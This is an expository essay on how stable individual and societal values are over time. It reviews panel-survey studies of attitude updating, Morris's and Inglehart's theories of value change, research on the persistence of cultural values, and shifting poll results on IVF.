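Suppose a woman rates her agreement with a statement as 2 in the first interview and 4 in the second. On the settled dispositions model, she has a fixed baseline and each answer departs from it temporarily. Both answers are then equally good evidence of the baseline, and the best guess for the third interview is their average, 3. On the active updating model, something moved her from 2 to 4 and she will stay there until something else moves her. The best guess is then 4, and her first answer adds nothing. Kiley and Vaisey combine the two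 models in one equation:

predicted third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here φ is the weight on the more recent answer, β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third, and α is a constant that captures any shift common to everyone. A φ of 0.5 is consistent with settled dispositions, and a φ close to 1 is consistent with active updating. If α is 0, β is 1 and φ is 0.6, the predicted answer for this woman is 3.2.

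Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, using interviews held two years apart between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of updating for about 40 per cent of the questions, and φ was between 0.5 and 0.6 for most questions. One question asked whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after a rape. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary, about half of them, or 129 people, would still have given the new answer in the third interview. The actual number was 147, so about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, seem to have made a lasting change.

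Views on gender, race, family and civil liberties mostly fitted the settled model. The clearest exception was gay rights, where answers to all six questions showed lasting change while leading politicians were publicly changing their positions. Support for legalising marijuana was also rising nationally, but Kiley and Vaisey found only weak updating and attributed most of the rise to younger people replacing older ones. Where updating differed by age, the young usually updated more. For example, answers about whether most people can be trusted showed evidence of updating only among people aged 30 or under.

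People also made lasting changes in whether they went to church, socialised in bars, kept a gun at home or belonged to a political party. Things outside the person help keep such changes in place. A new churchgoer makes friends who expect to see her on Sunday, and a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it. The general stability of attitudes is therefore a less reliable guide for forecasting, because a radical change would replace many of the institutions, companions and objects that now keep people's habits steady.

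The test also misses changes that affect everyone equally. If an upheaval raised everybody's answer by one point, α would account for the rise and φ would stay the same. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, partly addressed this with a method that can also detect shifts in the average. They treated each question in each three-interview panel as a separate case, which gave 536 cases. The settled model fitted better in 71 per cent of them and the updating model in 16 per cent, with the rest inconclusive. In 83 per cent, a model with neither updating nor any shift in the average fitted acceptably. But each panel covered only four years, and Vaisey and Kiley warn that even settled attitudes may undergo lasting change if circumstances change.

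Studies of longer periods give more weight to adult experience. *Change in Personal Culture over the Life Course* tested 428 measures from six long-running panels in five countries and found support for a model in which early experience has a lasting effect but people keep adapting to events such as changes in work and family. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* attributes the disagreement to researchers asking whether people change instead of how much. It measured the amount of change on 609 questions from five countries and found that change within individuals was common but generally small.

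Most of these questions concern attitudes, and an attitude can change while the value behind it stays the same. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) found that both were fairly stable, and that values seemed to influence later attitudes more than the reverse. The effects were small, though, and weakest for attitudes to foreigners and euthanasia. So a forecaster who knew a person's values perfectly could still be wrong about that person's opinions on particular issues.

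### Moral convictions

A person who opposes eating meat because she thinks it is wrong may keep that opinion longer than one who dislikes the taste. Psychologists tested this by asking 1,395 people, mostly American students and online workers, about a total of 19 subjects, ranging from coffee and football to gun control. Participants said how much each opinion rested on their moral beliefs, then gave their opinions again between two days and two months later. If two people who saw a strong moral basis for their opinions differed by 1 point at first, they differed by about 0.85 points later, compared with 0.73 points for people who saw a weaker moral basis.

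The difference remained after the psychologists controlled for how certain people were, but it varied considerably between topics. They also measured it over only a few weeks in which little happened. Many Americans see gay marriage as a moral matter, yet it is one of the few issues on which Kiley and Vaisey found lasting changes of opinion. People with a moral conviction may resist passing influences but still change their minds when people they respect do.

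### What people expect of their own values

People may be poor at predicting how much their own values will change. The psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson asked some people how much ten basic values had changed for them over the past ten years, and asked others how much they expected those values to change over the next ten. The first group reported more change than the second predicted. The psychologists called this the end-of-history illusion, because people seemed to think they had only recently become the person they would remain.

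The result compares people's memories with their predictions, and the error may be in the memories. If people exaggerate how different they used to be, their modest predictions could be about right. A prediction of little change also doesn't have to be a mistake. Suppose a man is sure that his rating of tradition will move by 2 points in the next decade but has no idea in which direction. If he has to give a single future rating on a questionnaire, his best guess is his present one. He will then be counted as expecting no change, even though he expects a large one.

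Comparing predictions with measured change avoids relying on people's memories. Silicon Canals reports on a 2026 study in which 887 American adults estimated how much people change between the ages of 15 and 90. Researchers compared these estimates with data from 166,971 people in four countries and found that the Americans had usually underestimated the net change in the main personality traits. This supports Quoidbach and his colleagues, although traits are not values, and the Americans were estimating how people in general change.

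Foad, Maio and Hanel (2020), in *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, point out that the end-of-history study recorded the size of changes but not their direction. In their first experiment, 124 British students with an average age of 21 rated the importance of values in their past, present and future. The students expected self-transcendence to keep becoming more important, but more slowly than before. They also expected self-enhancement to keep becoming more important, with no sign of slowing, which is hard to reconcile with a general illusion that change is over.

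These two groups of values are opposites in Schwartz's circle, yet the students seemed to expect to become both kinder and more ambitious. They did not expect a steady rise in conservation. Smallenbroek and colleagues found a quite different pattern when they followed Germans through their twenties and thirties, as self-enhancement fell and conservation rose. A later experiment by Foad and colleagues found some signs that older people are more aware of the conflict between opposing values, perhaps because they have had to choose between them.

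People's predictions about their future values can still be useful. Foad and colleagues found that the values people expected to hold helped predict what they intended to do, even after accounting for their present values. A student who expects to care about wealth may choose a career that makes her care about it. But she can only aim for conditions she can imagine, and all of these predictions were about ordinary adult life.

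### New countries, jobs and families

In Bardi and Goodwin's account, most value changes fade because a single experience is too weak to overcome years of habit. A change usually lasts only if its cause recurs. They name five possible causes, and a migrant is likely to encounter all of them. Suppose a cook leaves a village where family obligations come first for a city where people are expected to make their own way. The new language reminds her daily of independence (priming). Her employer rewards initiative (adaptation), and she comes to think of herself as one of the kitchen staff, who admire it (identification). After acting independently for a year, she concludes that independence must matter to her (consistency). An official might also lecture her on self-reliance (direct persuasion), but Bardi and Goodwin expect this to have the least effect, because people resist open attempts to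 change their values.

Some apparent changes in migrants' values may come from the language of the questionnaire. Bardi and Goodwin describe an experiment in which Chinese people fluent in English gave higher priority to individualistic values when they answered in English than in Chinese. A researcher who questioned the cook in her first language before the move and in her second language after it could mistake this effect for a lasting change.

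New occupations can also shift values. In a study that Bardi and Goodwin cite, employees whose jobs required them to direct their own work had become more self-directed ten years later. In two other studies they cite, business students came to care more about self-enhancement and less about self-transcendence. The evidence on parenthood is more mixed. British students who imagined having a child gave more importance to self-transcendence, but Smallenbroek and colleagues cite a study in which new mothers' priorities shifted towards conservation. Imagining a life change may therefore move people's values in a different direction from living through it, although these studies also differed in other ways.

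People do not always value what their surroundings reward, which makes their values harder to forecast. Schwartz and Bardi proposed that people tend to downgrade values they cannot pursue, but want security more when they lack it. Three research teams found that security had become more important to people after the terrorist attacks in Oklahoma City in 1995, on 11 September 2001 and in London in 2005. Smallenbroek and colleagues leave open whether the COVID-19 pandemic disturbed the usual course of people's values, and for how long.

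If the nurse had to live in a simulated world, she might gradually care less about contact with the physical world, as people in strict institutions come to care less about independence. Or she might care more about it, as people do about safety when they are deprived of it. Her present rating of its importance could be the same in either case.

The people in these panels may have kept their values only because their lives stayed much the same. Some evidence for this comes from a two-year study of Australian adults, described by Bardi and Goodwin, in which people who had been through more life-changing events showed more change in their values. Age was only marginally related to change, and having to adapt to a new situation mattered more. Older people's values may seem stable partly because they go through fewer such events.

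Migration is the strongest of these tests, since a person's language, work, laws and social circle can all change within a week. In the study that Steinert describes, the values of Poles who moved to Britain changed more than those of police recruits or students. But the Poles had chosen to move, and people tend to choose places and careers that suit them. Smallenbroek and colleagues report that English police recruits who already held particular values strongly were more likely to strengthen them during training. Present values may therefore predict the direction of change rather well when people choose their new conditions, because those values helped them choose, but would lose that advantage if nobody chose the change.

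Migrants also join people who already know how to live in the new place. When the cook comes to value independence, she may be responding to city life or copying her neighbours, and her questionnaire answers would be the same either way. The first people to live in simulated worlds would have no established residents to copy, so they might keep their old values longer or change in ways we couldn't predict from any present society.

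The end of communist rule in Eastern Europe, by contrast, changed conditions for people who had not moved. Bardi and Goodwin report that in samples from the first few years afterwards, the effects of the old regimes were clear in teachers' values and much weaker in students'. The students may have adapted faster, or they may have lived under communism for too short a time to absorb its values. Determining which explanation is right would require measurements of the same people from before the regimes fell.

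## How the values of societies have changed with technology and livelihood

When communism ended in Eastern Europe, most teachers and students kept their languages, homes and trades. Larger changes have happened at least twice, when people took up farming and when they took up industry. These are the closest we have to observed cases of radical change, but there are very few, and we have no surveys of the first farmers' values.

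### Energy and values

The archaeologist and historian Ian Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), argues that the way a society gets its energy largely determines its values. He sorts societies into three ideal types: foragers, who hunt and gather; farmers, who live off domesticated plants and animals; and users of fossil fuels. The figures below come from a summary of the book on the website of the think tank IEET. The Gini coefficient measures wealth inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything.

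| | Foragers | Farmers | Fossil-fuel users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per person per day (kcal) | about 5,000 | up to 30,000 | over 230,000 in the West by the 1970s |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 on average | 0.48 on average | 0.25 to 0.35 seems most sustainable |
| Political hierarchy | resisted | accepted | rejected, at least in theory |
| Inequality between men and women | moderate | steep | increasingly rejected |
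| Violence between individuals | acceptable in some disputes | discouraged | strongly opposed |

Morris thinks foragers killed one another far more often than people do now. According to a review quoted in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he estimates that 10 per cent or more of forager adults died violently, compared with roughly 5 per cent in farming societies and below 1 per cent in the world today.

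In Morris's account, each source of energy limits how many people can live together, which affects how they have to organise themselves. Foragers live in small bands and move often, so nobody can pile up possessions, and anyone who resents a would-be chief can leave. A !Kung San forager, asked about chiefs, replied that everyone was headman over himself. Farmers have to stay near their fields, and large farming populations need an elaborate division of labour. Farmers came to accept what Morris calls the Old Deal, in which some people have a duty to command and the rest to obey. Because land passed to legitimate children, men also became stricter about women's fidelity. Machines later made muscle less important, and industrial societies that wasted the talents of women and the poor fell behind those that used them.

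Competition between societies plays a large part in this account. For example, 1 per cent of farming villages might approve of hierarchy and, because they can raise bigger armies, grow in number by 5 per cent more per generation than other villages. They would then be in the majority after about 95 generations, or some 2,400 years, even if no villager ever changed her mind.

In that case, material conditions would predict later values very well. But we couldn't learn from them what an egalitarian villager would have come to value under a king, or what she would have endorsed after thinking about it, because her village was outcompeted. Real farmers must also have persuaded and imitated one another, but nobody knows how much each process contributed to the change.

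The evidence for foragers' and farmers' values is also limited. Bones and tools reveal little about what people approved of. Modern foragers have met farmers and traders, and mostly live on land that farmers didn't want, so their values may differ from those of earlier foragers. Even in ancient Athens, perhaps only one person in ten could read a little, so most surviving texts record the opinions of the elite. A low Gini coefficient among people who carry everything they own may reflect only how little they have, rather than a belief in equality.

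### Replies to Morris

Morris's book includes replies by four critics. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, sides with two of them, the historian Jonathan Spence and the classicist Richard Seaford, who think Morris simplifies too much. Spence says the book gives no sense of what it was like to live in these societies. Seaford argues that classical Athens, a farming-age society with a democracy, is too important to treat as a minor exception. Morris answers that all scholarship simplifies, and that how much it should simplify depends on the problem.

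Athens is the more serious difficulty for a forecaster, because it suggests that people with the same basic source of energy can have very different politics. Morris replies that trading cities drew in extra energy from elsewhere, and that Athenian democracy excluded women and slaves. But Ranalli (2016), in *Fueling Value Change*, asks how Egyptian potash in Athens or spices in Venice could have made anyone more egalitarian. He thinks trade itself made people more egalitarian, by rewarding initiative and letting them rise socially. If he is right, a forecaster needs to know both what energy source people will use and how they will organise their work, and the organisation of work is harder to predict.

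Ranalli also points out that Morris omits pastoralists, who lived by herding animals and prized toughness, loyalty and honour. Pastoralist warriors became the ruling class in farming societies from Egypt to China, so rulers and peasants in the same society could have quite different values.

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard questions whether people could hold values in the way Morris describes. As van de Poel summarises her argument, people who realised that their values only served a social function would probably stop subscribing to them. This matters for reflected values because a fully informed person would know why she held her values. A farmer who respected his lord because he thought God had appointed the lord might lose that respect on learning that villages with obedient peasants won more wars. He might also decide that winning wars was a good enough reason to obey.

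Korsgaard and Seaford also suspect that elites used ideology to make farmers accept hierarchy. Morris finds it incredible that anyone could have fooled animals as clever as humans for ten thousand years, and credits farmers with common sense. Neither explanation includes the possibility that parents sincerely taught their children to respect rank because their own parents had taught them to. Children could then have accepted hierarchy without a good reason and without anyone planning to deceive them.

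The novelist Margaret Atwood discusses the future of energy capture and what might happen if civilisation collapsed. Morris thinks a collapse could return people to the values of earlier ages. That would be a good test of his theory, because energy use has mostly risen so far, along with many other things that could also explain why values changed.

### Security and self-expression

Inglehart attributed modern changes in values to security rather than energy. His scarcity hypothesis is that people put material needs first when they lack food or safety, and his socialisation hypothesis is that they form their values mainly before adulthood and change them little afterwards. Together, these imply that a society's values will lag behind its wealth by a generation or more.

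For example, suppose 20 per cent of people who grew up poor put self-expression first, and 60 per cent of those who grew up secure do. When the secure generation is a quarter of the population, 30 per cent of the whole population puts self-expression first. When it is three quarters, 50 per cent does, even though no individual's values have changed.

Researchers test the theory with the World Values Survey, which began in 1981 and has covered more than 100 countries. Each round uses a new sample of people, so researchers can track countries and generations but not individuals. For his best-known measure, Inglehart asked people to choose the two most important goals for their country from a list of four: keeping order, giving people more say in government, fighting rising prices and protecting free speech. He counted those who chose more say in government and free speech as "postmaterialists".

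In 2000 Inglehart and the sociologist Wayne Baker reported that, across 65 societies, economic development tended to go with more tolerance, trust and political participation. But the values of countries with a Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or Communist past remained distinct from one another even after allowing for wealth. This suggests that forecasters can more reliably predict the direction in which a country's values will change than where they will end up.

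The political scientists Harold Clarke and Nitish Dutt criticized the measure in 1991 because its list included rising prices but not unemployment. A man afraid of losing his job during a recession with low inflation might therefore pick free speech and be counted as a postmaterialist. Other researchers have found that answers to the survey's questions aren't related to each other in the same way in every country, which makes comparisons between countries less reliable.

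Another objection is that adults' values may change more than Inglehart allowed. Van de Poel cites evidence that the COVID-19 pandemic affected the values Inglehart studied. Inglehart accepted that recessions could shift values temporarily, but expected these shifts to cancel out while the changes between generations accumulated. The surveys alone also can't show whether security makes people tolerant, because education, democracy and religious history vary with wealth, and tolerance may itself help a country grow rich.

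### Whether countries are becoming more alike

If wealth pushed every country towards the same values, their values should have become more alike as the world grew richer. The psychologists Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev tested this in 2024 using answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to 40 survey questions between 1981 and 2022. For each question, they calculated how much the average answers differed between countries and whether those differences grew from one round of the survey to the next.

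The spread grew on 27 of the 40 questions. The overall effect was modest, since an increase of one standard deviation in time was associated with an increase of 0.17 standard deviations in spread. But on some questions the spread rose much more between the first and last rounds: by 141 per cent for the justifiability of homosexuality, 94 per cent for prostitution, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for the importance of obedience in children.

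Much of this reflects a growing gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while in Pakistan the share rose from 32 to 49 per cent. Hong Kong and Canada provide a better test of the effect of wealth, because income per person roughly doubled in both between 2000 and 2020, from about $25,000 to $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, the rated justifiability of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Both rose, as Inglehart would have expected, but the gap between them grew by half.

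Jackson and Medvedev checked that the result did not come from new countries joining the survey. In 33 countries with data from each of three decades, values were further apart in the 2000s and 2010s than in the 1990s, but no further apart in the 2010s than in the 2000s. They also found that rich countries tended to share values with each other and neighbours became more similar. The effect of geographical closeness on similarity rose from 0.16 to 0.35 over the survey's seven rounds.

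Values that diverged over forty years could still converge later. If two countries followed the same path thirty years apart, with approval of divorce rising by 0.02 a year from 0.1 to 0.7, the gap between them would grow from nothing to 0.6 in the first thirty years and close again in the next thirty. Inglehart's lag between wealth and values could produce this pattern, and Jackson and Medvedev allow that Gulf states such as Qatar may not have been rich long enough to become more secular. But a delay doesn't explain why Pakistanis came to value obedience more. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that wealth and power may lead some countries to affirm their own traditions. If so, a forecaster would need to know a country's traditions as well as its future wealth.

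### How a technology changes a value

National averages can't show how a particular technology alters what people care about. The technology may change only how hard it is to act on a value. IEET's summary describes how household machines made housework easier and how industry made muscle less important, which removed much of the practical reason for separating men's work from women's. Someone who had accepted that separation only because it kept the family fed could then drop it without caring any less about the family.

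Technology can also create options that no existing rule covers. When doctors introduced in vitro fertilisation, for instance, couples had to decide what to do with spare embryos. Technology can lead people to broaden existing concepts too. The American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued in 1890 that instant photographs and intrusive newspapers made a legal right to privacy necessary, because people could now be exposed to strangers without anyone entering their homes.

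Technology can change priorities by causing harm that people had not had to consider before. De Wildt and van de Poel (2024), in *Modelling Value Change*, treat values as tools for recognising and solving moral problems. A society that burns coal may not see pollution as a moral problem if it has no environmental values. As the damage grows, the problem becomes hard to deny, and people may start to value sustainability. Sometimes they only need to reinterpret an old value, and the new interpretation may either fade or spread through the society and last. People with environmental values may then replace coal with wind power, so values also affect technology.

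De Wildt and van de Poel simulated this process on a computer. The simulation reproduced both sudden moral revolutions and societies that remained stuck with a technology they found unacceptable. They make clear that this shows only that their assumptions are enough to produce these patterns, not that real societies work the same way.

Changes in values are easiest to predict when a technology only changes costs, as the return of plenty did for the woman who saved stale bread. But van de Poel thinks there are no general laws of value change. A mechanism that explains one case may be absent from the next or operate alongside other mechanisms.

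### Contraception and premarital sex

Contraception is the best-studied example. Jesús Fernández-Villaverde, Jeremy Greenwood and Nezih Guner (2014) report that about 6 per cent of American women in 1900 had had premarital sex by the age of 19, compared with about 75 per cent a century later. Attitudes changed more slowly than behaviour. In 1968, about 40 per cent of 19-year-old women had had premarital sex, but only 15 per cent of women had a permissive attitude towards it. By 1983, the figures were 73 and 45 per cent.

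The three economists explain the change through the harm an unwanted pregnancy can do. In their model, parents put time and effort into teaching their daughters to be ashamed of premarital sex, and they put in more when a birth outside marriage would harm their daughters more. Better contraception reduces the risk of pregnancy, so parents, churches and governments have less reason to instill that shame.

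Here is a simplified version with invented numbers. Suppose a relationship before marriage is worth 10 to a young woman and an unwanted birth would be a loss of 50. If the chance of a birth is 60 per cent, the expected loss is 30, and the relationship leaves her worse off by 20. Parents who could prevent it by teaching her shame, at a loss of 5 to themselves, would have good reason to do so. If contraception reduces the chance to 10 per cent, the expected loss falls to 5, the relationship leaves her better off by 5, and teaching her shame would only do harm.

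The parents in this example have the same final value throughout, their daughter's welfare, but the daughters' values change from one generation to the next. If her parents taught her well, the daughter would feel ashamed even of sex that carried no risk, whereas her own daughter might not feel ashamed at all. Whether values changed therefore depends on which family member one asks about.

The model explains why shame declined throughout a century in which condoms and other contraceptives became more effective, not just after the pill arrived in 1960. It also predicts that poorer parents, whose daughters had less to lose, would teach shame less strictly. But during the same century, women entered paid work, families moved to cities where neighbours knew less about them, and churches weakened. The long delay between the change in behaviour and the change in approval would also fit a different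 explanation, in which young people ignored the rule for various reasons and later stopped believing in it.

Van de Poel lists four ways a society's values can change, and sexual morality may have changed in all of them. Chastity became less important relative to other values, and fewer people subscribed to it at all. People may have reinterpreted sexual responsibility to mean taking precautions rather than waiting for marriage. Some would add that sexual fulfilment became a value in its own right, though others would call it an old pleasure that had become safer to pursue. A forecaster in 1900 who knew that contraception would improve might have predicted the first two changes, but the other two would have been much harder to predict.

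### Values that outlast their conditions

If values depended only on people's present circumstances, they would change soon after those circumstances did. Economists have looked for evidence that values persist, often by comparing people today whose ancestors lived in different ways.

In 1970 the economist Ester Boserup suggested that the plough had shaped ideas about men's and women's work. Ploughing takes a lot of upper-body strength, which favoured men, while women did much of the farming where people used hoes and digging sticks. Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn (2013) tested this by combining records of how ethnic groups traditionally farmed with maps of where their descendants live now. In countries where more people had plough-using ancestors, fewer women worked outside the home, and people were more likely to agree that men should have priority when jobs are scarce.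 After allowing for other differences, women's employment was more than 10 percentage points lower in a country where everyone had such ancestors than in one where nobody did.

People who already wanted women to stay at home might have been quicker to take up the plough. To address this, the three economists compared places whose soil and climate suited crops that benefit from ploughing, such as wheat and barley, with places suited to crops that benefit less, such as millet and sorghum. They also studied the children of immigrants, who grew up under the same laws and in the same labour market. Daughters of families from plough-using countries were still less likely to work, so the difference seems to depend partly on what families pass on.

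The differences between societies persist here, much like rank-order stability between individuals, but women's employment can still rise enormously in all of them. Studies of this kind can help a forecaster predict which societies will be more egalitarian than others, but not how egalitarian any of them will be.

Germany is a much shorter test case. Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) used surveys from 1997 and 2002 that asked whether the state or private individuals should provide for people who were unemployed, ill or old. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, after allowing for income and other circumstances. The difference was greater among older people, who had lived under communism for longer. It narrowed between the two surveys, and the economists estimated that it would disappear in one to two generations, although an estimate based on five years of change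 is rough.

The comparison is only fair if the two populations would have had similar attitudes had the country never been divided. In 2020 the economists Sascha Becker, Lukas Mergele and Ludger Woessmann showed that the future East already differed from the future West before the Second World War. For example, it had a larger working class and fewer churchgoers. About a fifth of East Germans also left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who disliked state control were presumably among the most eager to leave. Communism may therefore explain less of the later difference than it seems to.

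Giuliano and Nunn (2021) asked why some societies hold on to their traditions more than others. Copying one's parents works well when conditions stay as they knew them. Suppose suitable customs bring a benefit of 10 and outdated customs bring none. Copying takes no effort, while working out new customs always produces suitable ones but takes effort that lowers the benefit to 7. If there is a 10 per cent chance that conditions have changed, copying brings an average benefit of 9. If the chance is 50 per cent, the average is only 5. The two approaches are equally good at 30 per cent.

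To test this idea, Giuliano and Nunn measured how much the climate had varied between 20-year generations from the year 500 to 1900. People whose ancestors had lived with more variable climates considered tradition less important, and their societies' customs had persisted less. Among children of immigrants, those with such ancestors were also less likely to speak the ancestral language at home or to marry within their group. If the theory is right, attachment to tradition is a response to past conditions, and several generations of rapid change might weaken it, which would make a society's present values a worse guide to its later ones.

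Persistence studies are statistically weaker than they appear because neighbouring countries resemble each other in climate, religion, language and much else. A hundred countries therefore provide far fewer than a hundred independent pieces of evidence. The economist Morgan Kelly re-examined more than two dozen persistence studies and found that random numbers, generated so that nearby places had similar ones, often explained the modern outcome as well as the historical cause did. Comparing immigrants' children in one country reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because their families still come from regions that differ in many ways. Historians add that these studies tend to skip the centuries between the cause and the outcome, so they can't show how parents passed the attitude on.

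### What a farmer could have foreseen

What French peasants valued in 1700 might have been a misleading guide to what people would value three centuries later. When European reformers visited the countryside later in the eighteenth century, many were astonished to find that peasants thought it right for a few people to be rich and powerful. Peasants who rebelled usually demanded a better king or the return of old rights, and rarely an end to the monarchy.

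A forecaster who extrapolated from historical trends would also have been wrong. On Morris's figures, the move from foraging to farming raised energy capture from 5,000 to 30,000 kilocalories a day and the Gini coefficient from 0.25 to 0.48. A straight line through these points gives a Gini coefficient of about 2.3 at 230,000 kilocalories, but the maximum is 1. A more sensible forecaster would have fitted a curve that stayed below 1, but he would still have expected more energy to bring more hierarchy, whereas people in fact turned against hierarchy.

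The steward would have done better to look at unusual cases. He could have read about democracy in Athens, merchants in Venice, and the Essenes, an ancient egalitarian Jewish sect. In the 1640s, Chinese peasants who called themselves "Levelling Kings" had demanded to know who gave their masters the right to treat them as serfs. He could have learned from such cases that farmers were capable of egalitarian values and that trade seemed to encourage them. But he could not have known that coal and steam would make those values common. It is easy to pick out the right exceptions once we know how things turned out.

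Ranalli thinks some motives recur under all three sources of energy. People try to dominate others, who resist. People also want both security and autonomy, but trade them off differently. Poor farmers gave up autonomy for a lord's protection, whereas aristocrats took risks to keep theirs. Industry and the modern state then let more people have both. The steward could reasonably have predicted that his descendants would still want security and autonomy, and perhaps that they would demand more autonomy if they felt safe. But he could hardly have predicted votes for women from this, since he might have thought a woman had autonomy if she could run her household without interference.

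### Old values and new facts

These historical changes might be changes in final values, or people might have applied the same final values to new facts. Before slavery was abolished, for example, some slaveholders claimed that certain people were naturally fit only for slavery. A slaveholder's grandson who opposed slavery because he knew this was false might have had the same concern for human welfare as his grandfather. But the grandfather might have believed the claim because it suited him, and cared very little about the people he owned. In that case the grandson had different values as well as better information.

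Morris tells a story about himself that can also be read in several ways. He and a companion arrived in Kenya determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with underpaid local servants. They soon found they couldn't look after themselves, and hired local women to cook and fetch water. Morris takes this as a sign that people adopt the values their way of life requires. Pitetti replies that Kenya and England belong to the same world economy, and that Morris had depended on poorly paid foreign labour in England as well, where it was easier to overlook. Alternatively, Morris may have valued equality as much as ever but found it harder to live by in a place without taps.

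An attitude that outlasts the conditions that produced it may still rest on a factual belief rather than a final value. If an American woman stays at home because her ancestors ploughed, the plough can't be her own reason. But her parents might have passed on a factual belief, such as that children suffer when their mothers work, as easily as a final value. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln found that East Germans were more likely than West Germans to think that social conditions, rather than individual effort, determine how people fare. Two people who care equally about the poor may want different welfare states if they disagree about these causes.

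To tell whether moral judgments changed because of new facts or new values, researchers would need cases in which only the facts changed. Facts and values usually changed together, over decades in which one generation also replaced another. Surveys mostly recorded people's moral judgments, and the reasons people gave may not have been the ones that moved them. Historians can sometimes look for a case in which the usual reason didn't apply. If parents in 1900 condemned premarital sex only because it led to pregnancy, they should have had no objection when the woman was past childbearing. Most would probably have objected anyway, but perhaps only because a rule with exceptions is harder to teach and enforce.

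An interviewer in 1900 could have asked those parents whether they would still object if pregnancy were impossible. They might have sincerely said yes, then changed their minds within a few years of living with reliable contraception.

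## Judging technologies and ways of life before living with them

The parents of 1900 would have been judging a world they had never lived in, as people do when a pollster asks them about a technology that hardly anyone has used. Some writers think such answers are nearly useless for predicting later attitudes, because revulsion fades once people encounter the technology. Their favourite example is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in a woman's womb.

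### The polls on in vitro fertilisation

Reason's *From Yuck to Yippee*, a column by the science journalist Ronald Bailey, gives the usual account of how Americans came to accept IVF. In 1969 a Harris poll found that most Americans considered test-tube babies "against God's will". Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in England in July 1978, and within weeks 60 per cent of Americans approved of the procedure. Bailey thinks contraception won acceptance in the same way and expects that human cloning and genetic enhancement will too. The Center for Genetics and Society, an organisation wary of both, objects that people who argue this way are rewriting history, and that the public was fascinated and approving from the start.

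The two polls covered different practices. Weber's *Pandora's Baby*, a review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, reports that in 1969 more than half of adults thought artificial insemination, surrogate motherhood and IVF were against God's will and would "encourage promiscuity". Gallup's question of August 1978, reprinted in the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), described a doctor fertilising a wife's egg with her husband's sperm. Gallup told respondents that some people opposed the operation as "not natural", while others favoured it because it would "allow a husband and wife to have a child" when they otherwise couldn't, and asked which view was closer to their own. Sixty per cent chose the favourable view and 27 per cent the other. Asked to suppose that they were married, wanted a child and could not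 have one, 53 per cent said they would undergo the procedure and 36 per cent said they would not.

Someone could have given the hostile answer in 1969 and the friendly one in 1978 without changing her mind. In another poll, from August 1978, Harris interviewed 1,501 American women by telephone. Eighty-five per cent wanted IVF to be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, 22 per cent to single women who could not, and 11 per cent to lesbians or homosexuals. Yet only 52 per cent of the same women said they approved of the procedure, 33 points fewer than wanted it available to married couples. Differences in the questions could easily explain the change between 1969 and 1978 as well.

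Polls with different questions can still rule out some explanations. Gallup began interviewing ten days after the birth, when almost no American could have known anyone who had used IVF, so everyday contact can't explain the majority in favour. News of one healthy baby might explain part of it. Kiefer (2003), in *The Birth of In Vitro Fertilization*, recalls that even doctors had disagreed about whether IVF could produce a normal child, and 63 per cent of the women in the Harris poll wanted it prohibited until further tests had shown its effect on birth defects. That objection is instrumental, so the birth of healthy children could remove it without changing anyone's final values.

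Gallup also found that 75 per cent of people who could explain IVF favoured it, against 53 per cent of those who couldn't. The advisers' report to HEW, then the US health department, treated this as a sign that knowledge led to acceptance. But people who had been to college were more likely both to understand IVF and to favour it, so education or something that goes with it might account for the difference.

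To measure a change in opinion, pollsters have to repeat the same question. Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues (2003), in *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*, report 14 Australian surveys that each asked about 1,000 people whether they approved of IVF "for helping married couples who can't have children". Seventy-seven per cent approved in July 1981. Approval fell by about 8 points the next year, perhaps because of publicity about discarded embryos, but reached 86 per cent in 2001. Approval was therefore high from the start, and its rise over twenty years was much smaller than the gap between the answers to Harris's two questions.

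Opinions on related practices changed in different ways. In 1982, 45 per cent of Australians approved of couples donating spare embryos to other couples, 30 per cent disapproved and 25 per cent were undecided. By 1993 approval had risen to 65 per cent but disapproval was still 30 per cent, apparently because undecided people had made up their minds. On surrogacy, 44 per cent disapproved in 1982, when the question did not mention payment. In 1993, 59 per cent disapproved of commercial surrogacy and 36 per cent of altruistic surrogacy. More discussion seems to have led people to distinguish between the two, a distinction they could not express in answering the first question.

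Among Australians, approval of lesbians using donor sperm rose from 7 per cent in 1993 to 31 per cent in 2000. Donor insemination was already an old technique, so people had probably changed their attitudes to lesbians rather than to the technology. A forecaster who attributed the whole rise to familiarity with the procedure would mispredict how people would respond to the next one.

The same caution applies to recent American figures. Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos* reports that in May 2024, 82 per cent considered IVF morally acceptable and 10 per cent morally wrong. An article in The Conversation compares a similar figure from 2013, when 12 per cent told the Pew Research Center that IVF was morally wrong, with the roughly 28 per cent who opposed it in 1978, and concludes that opposition fell significantly. Opposition may well have fallen, but the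 comparison doesn't establish this, because a person can side with those who find an operation unnatural without believing that anyone who has it does wrong.

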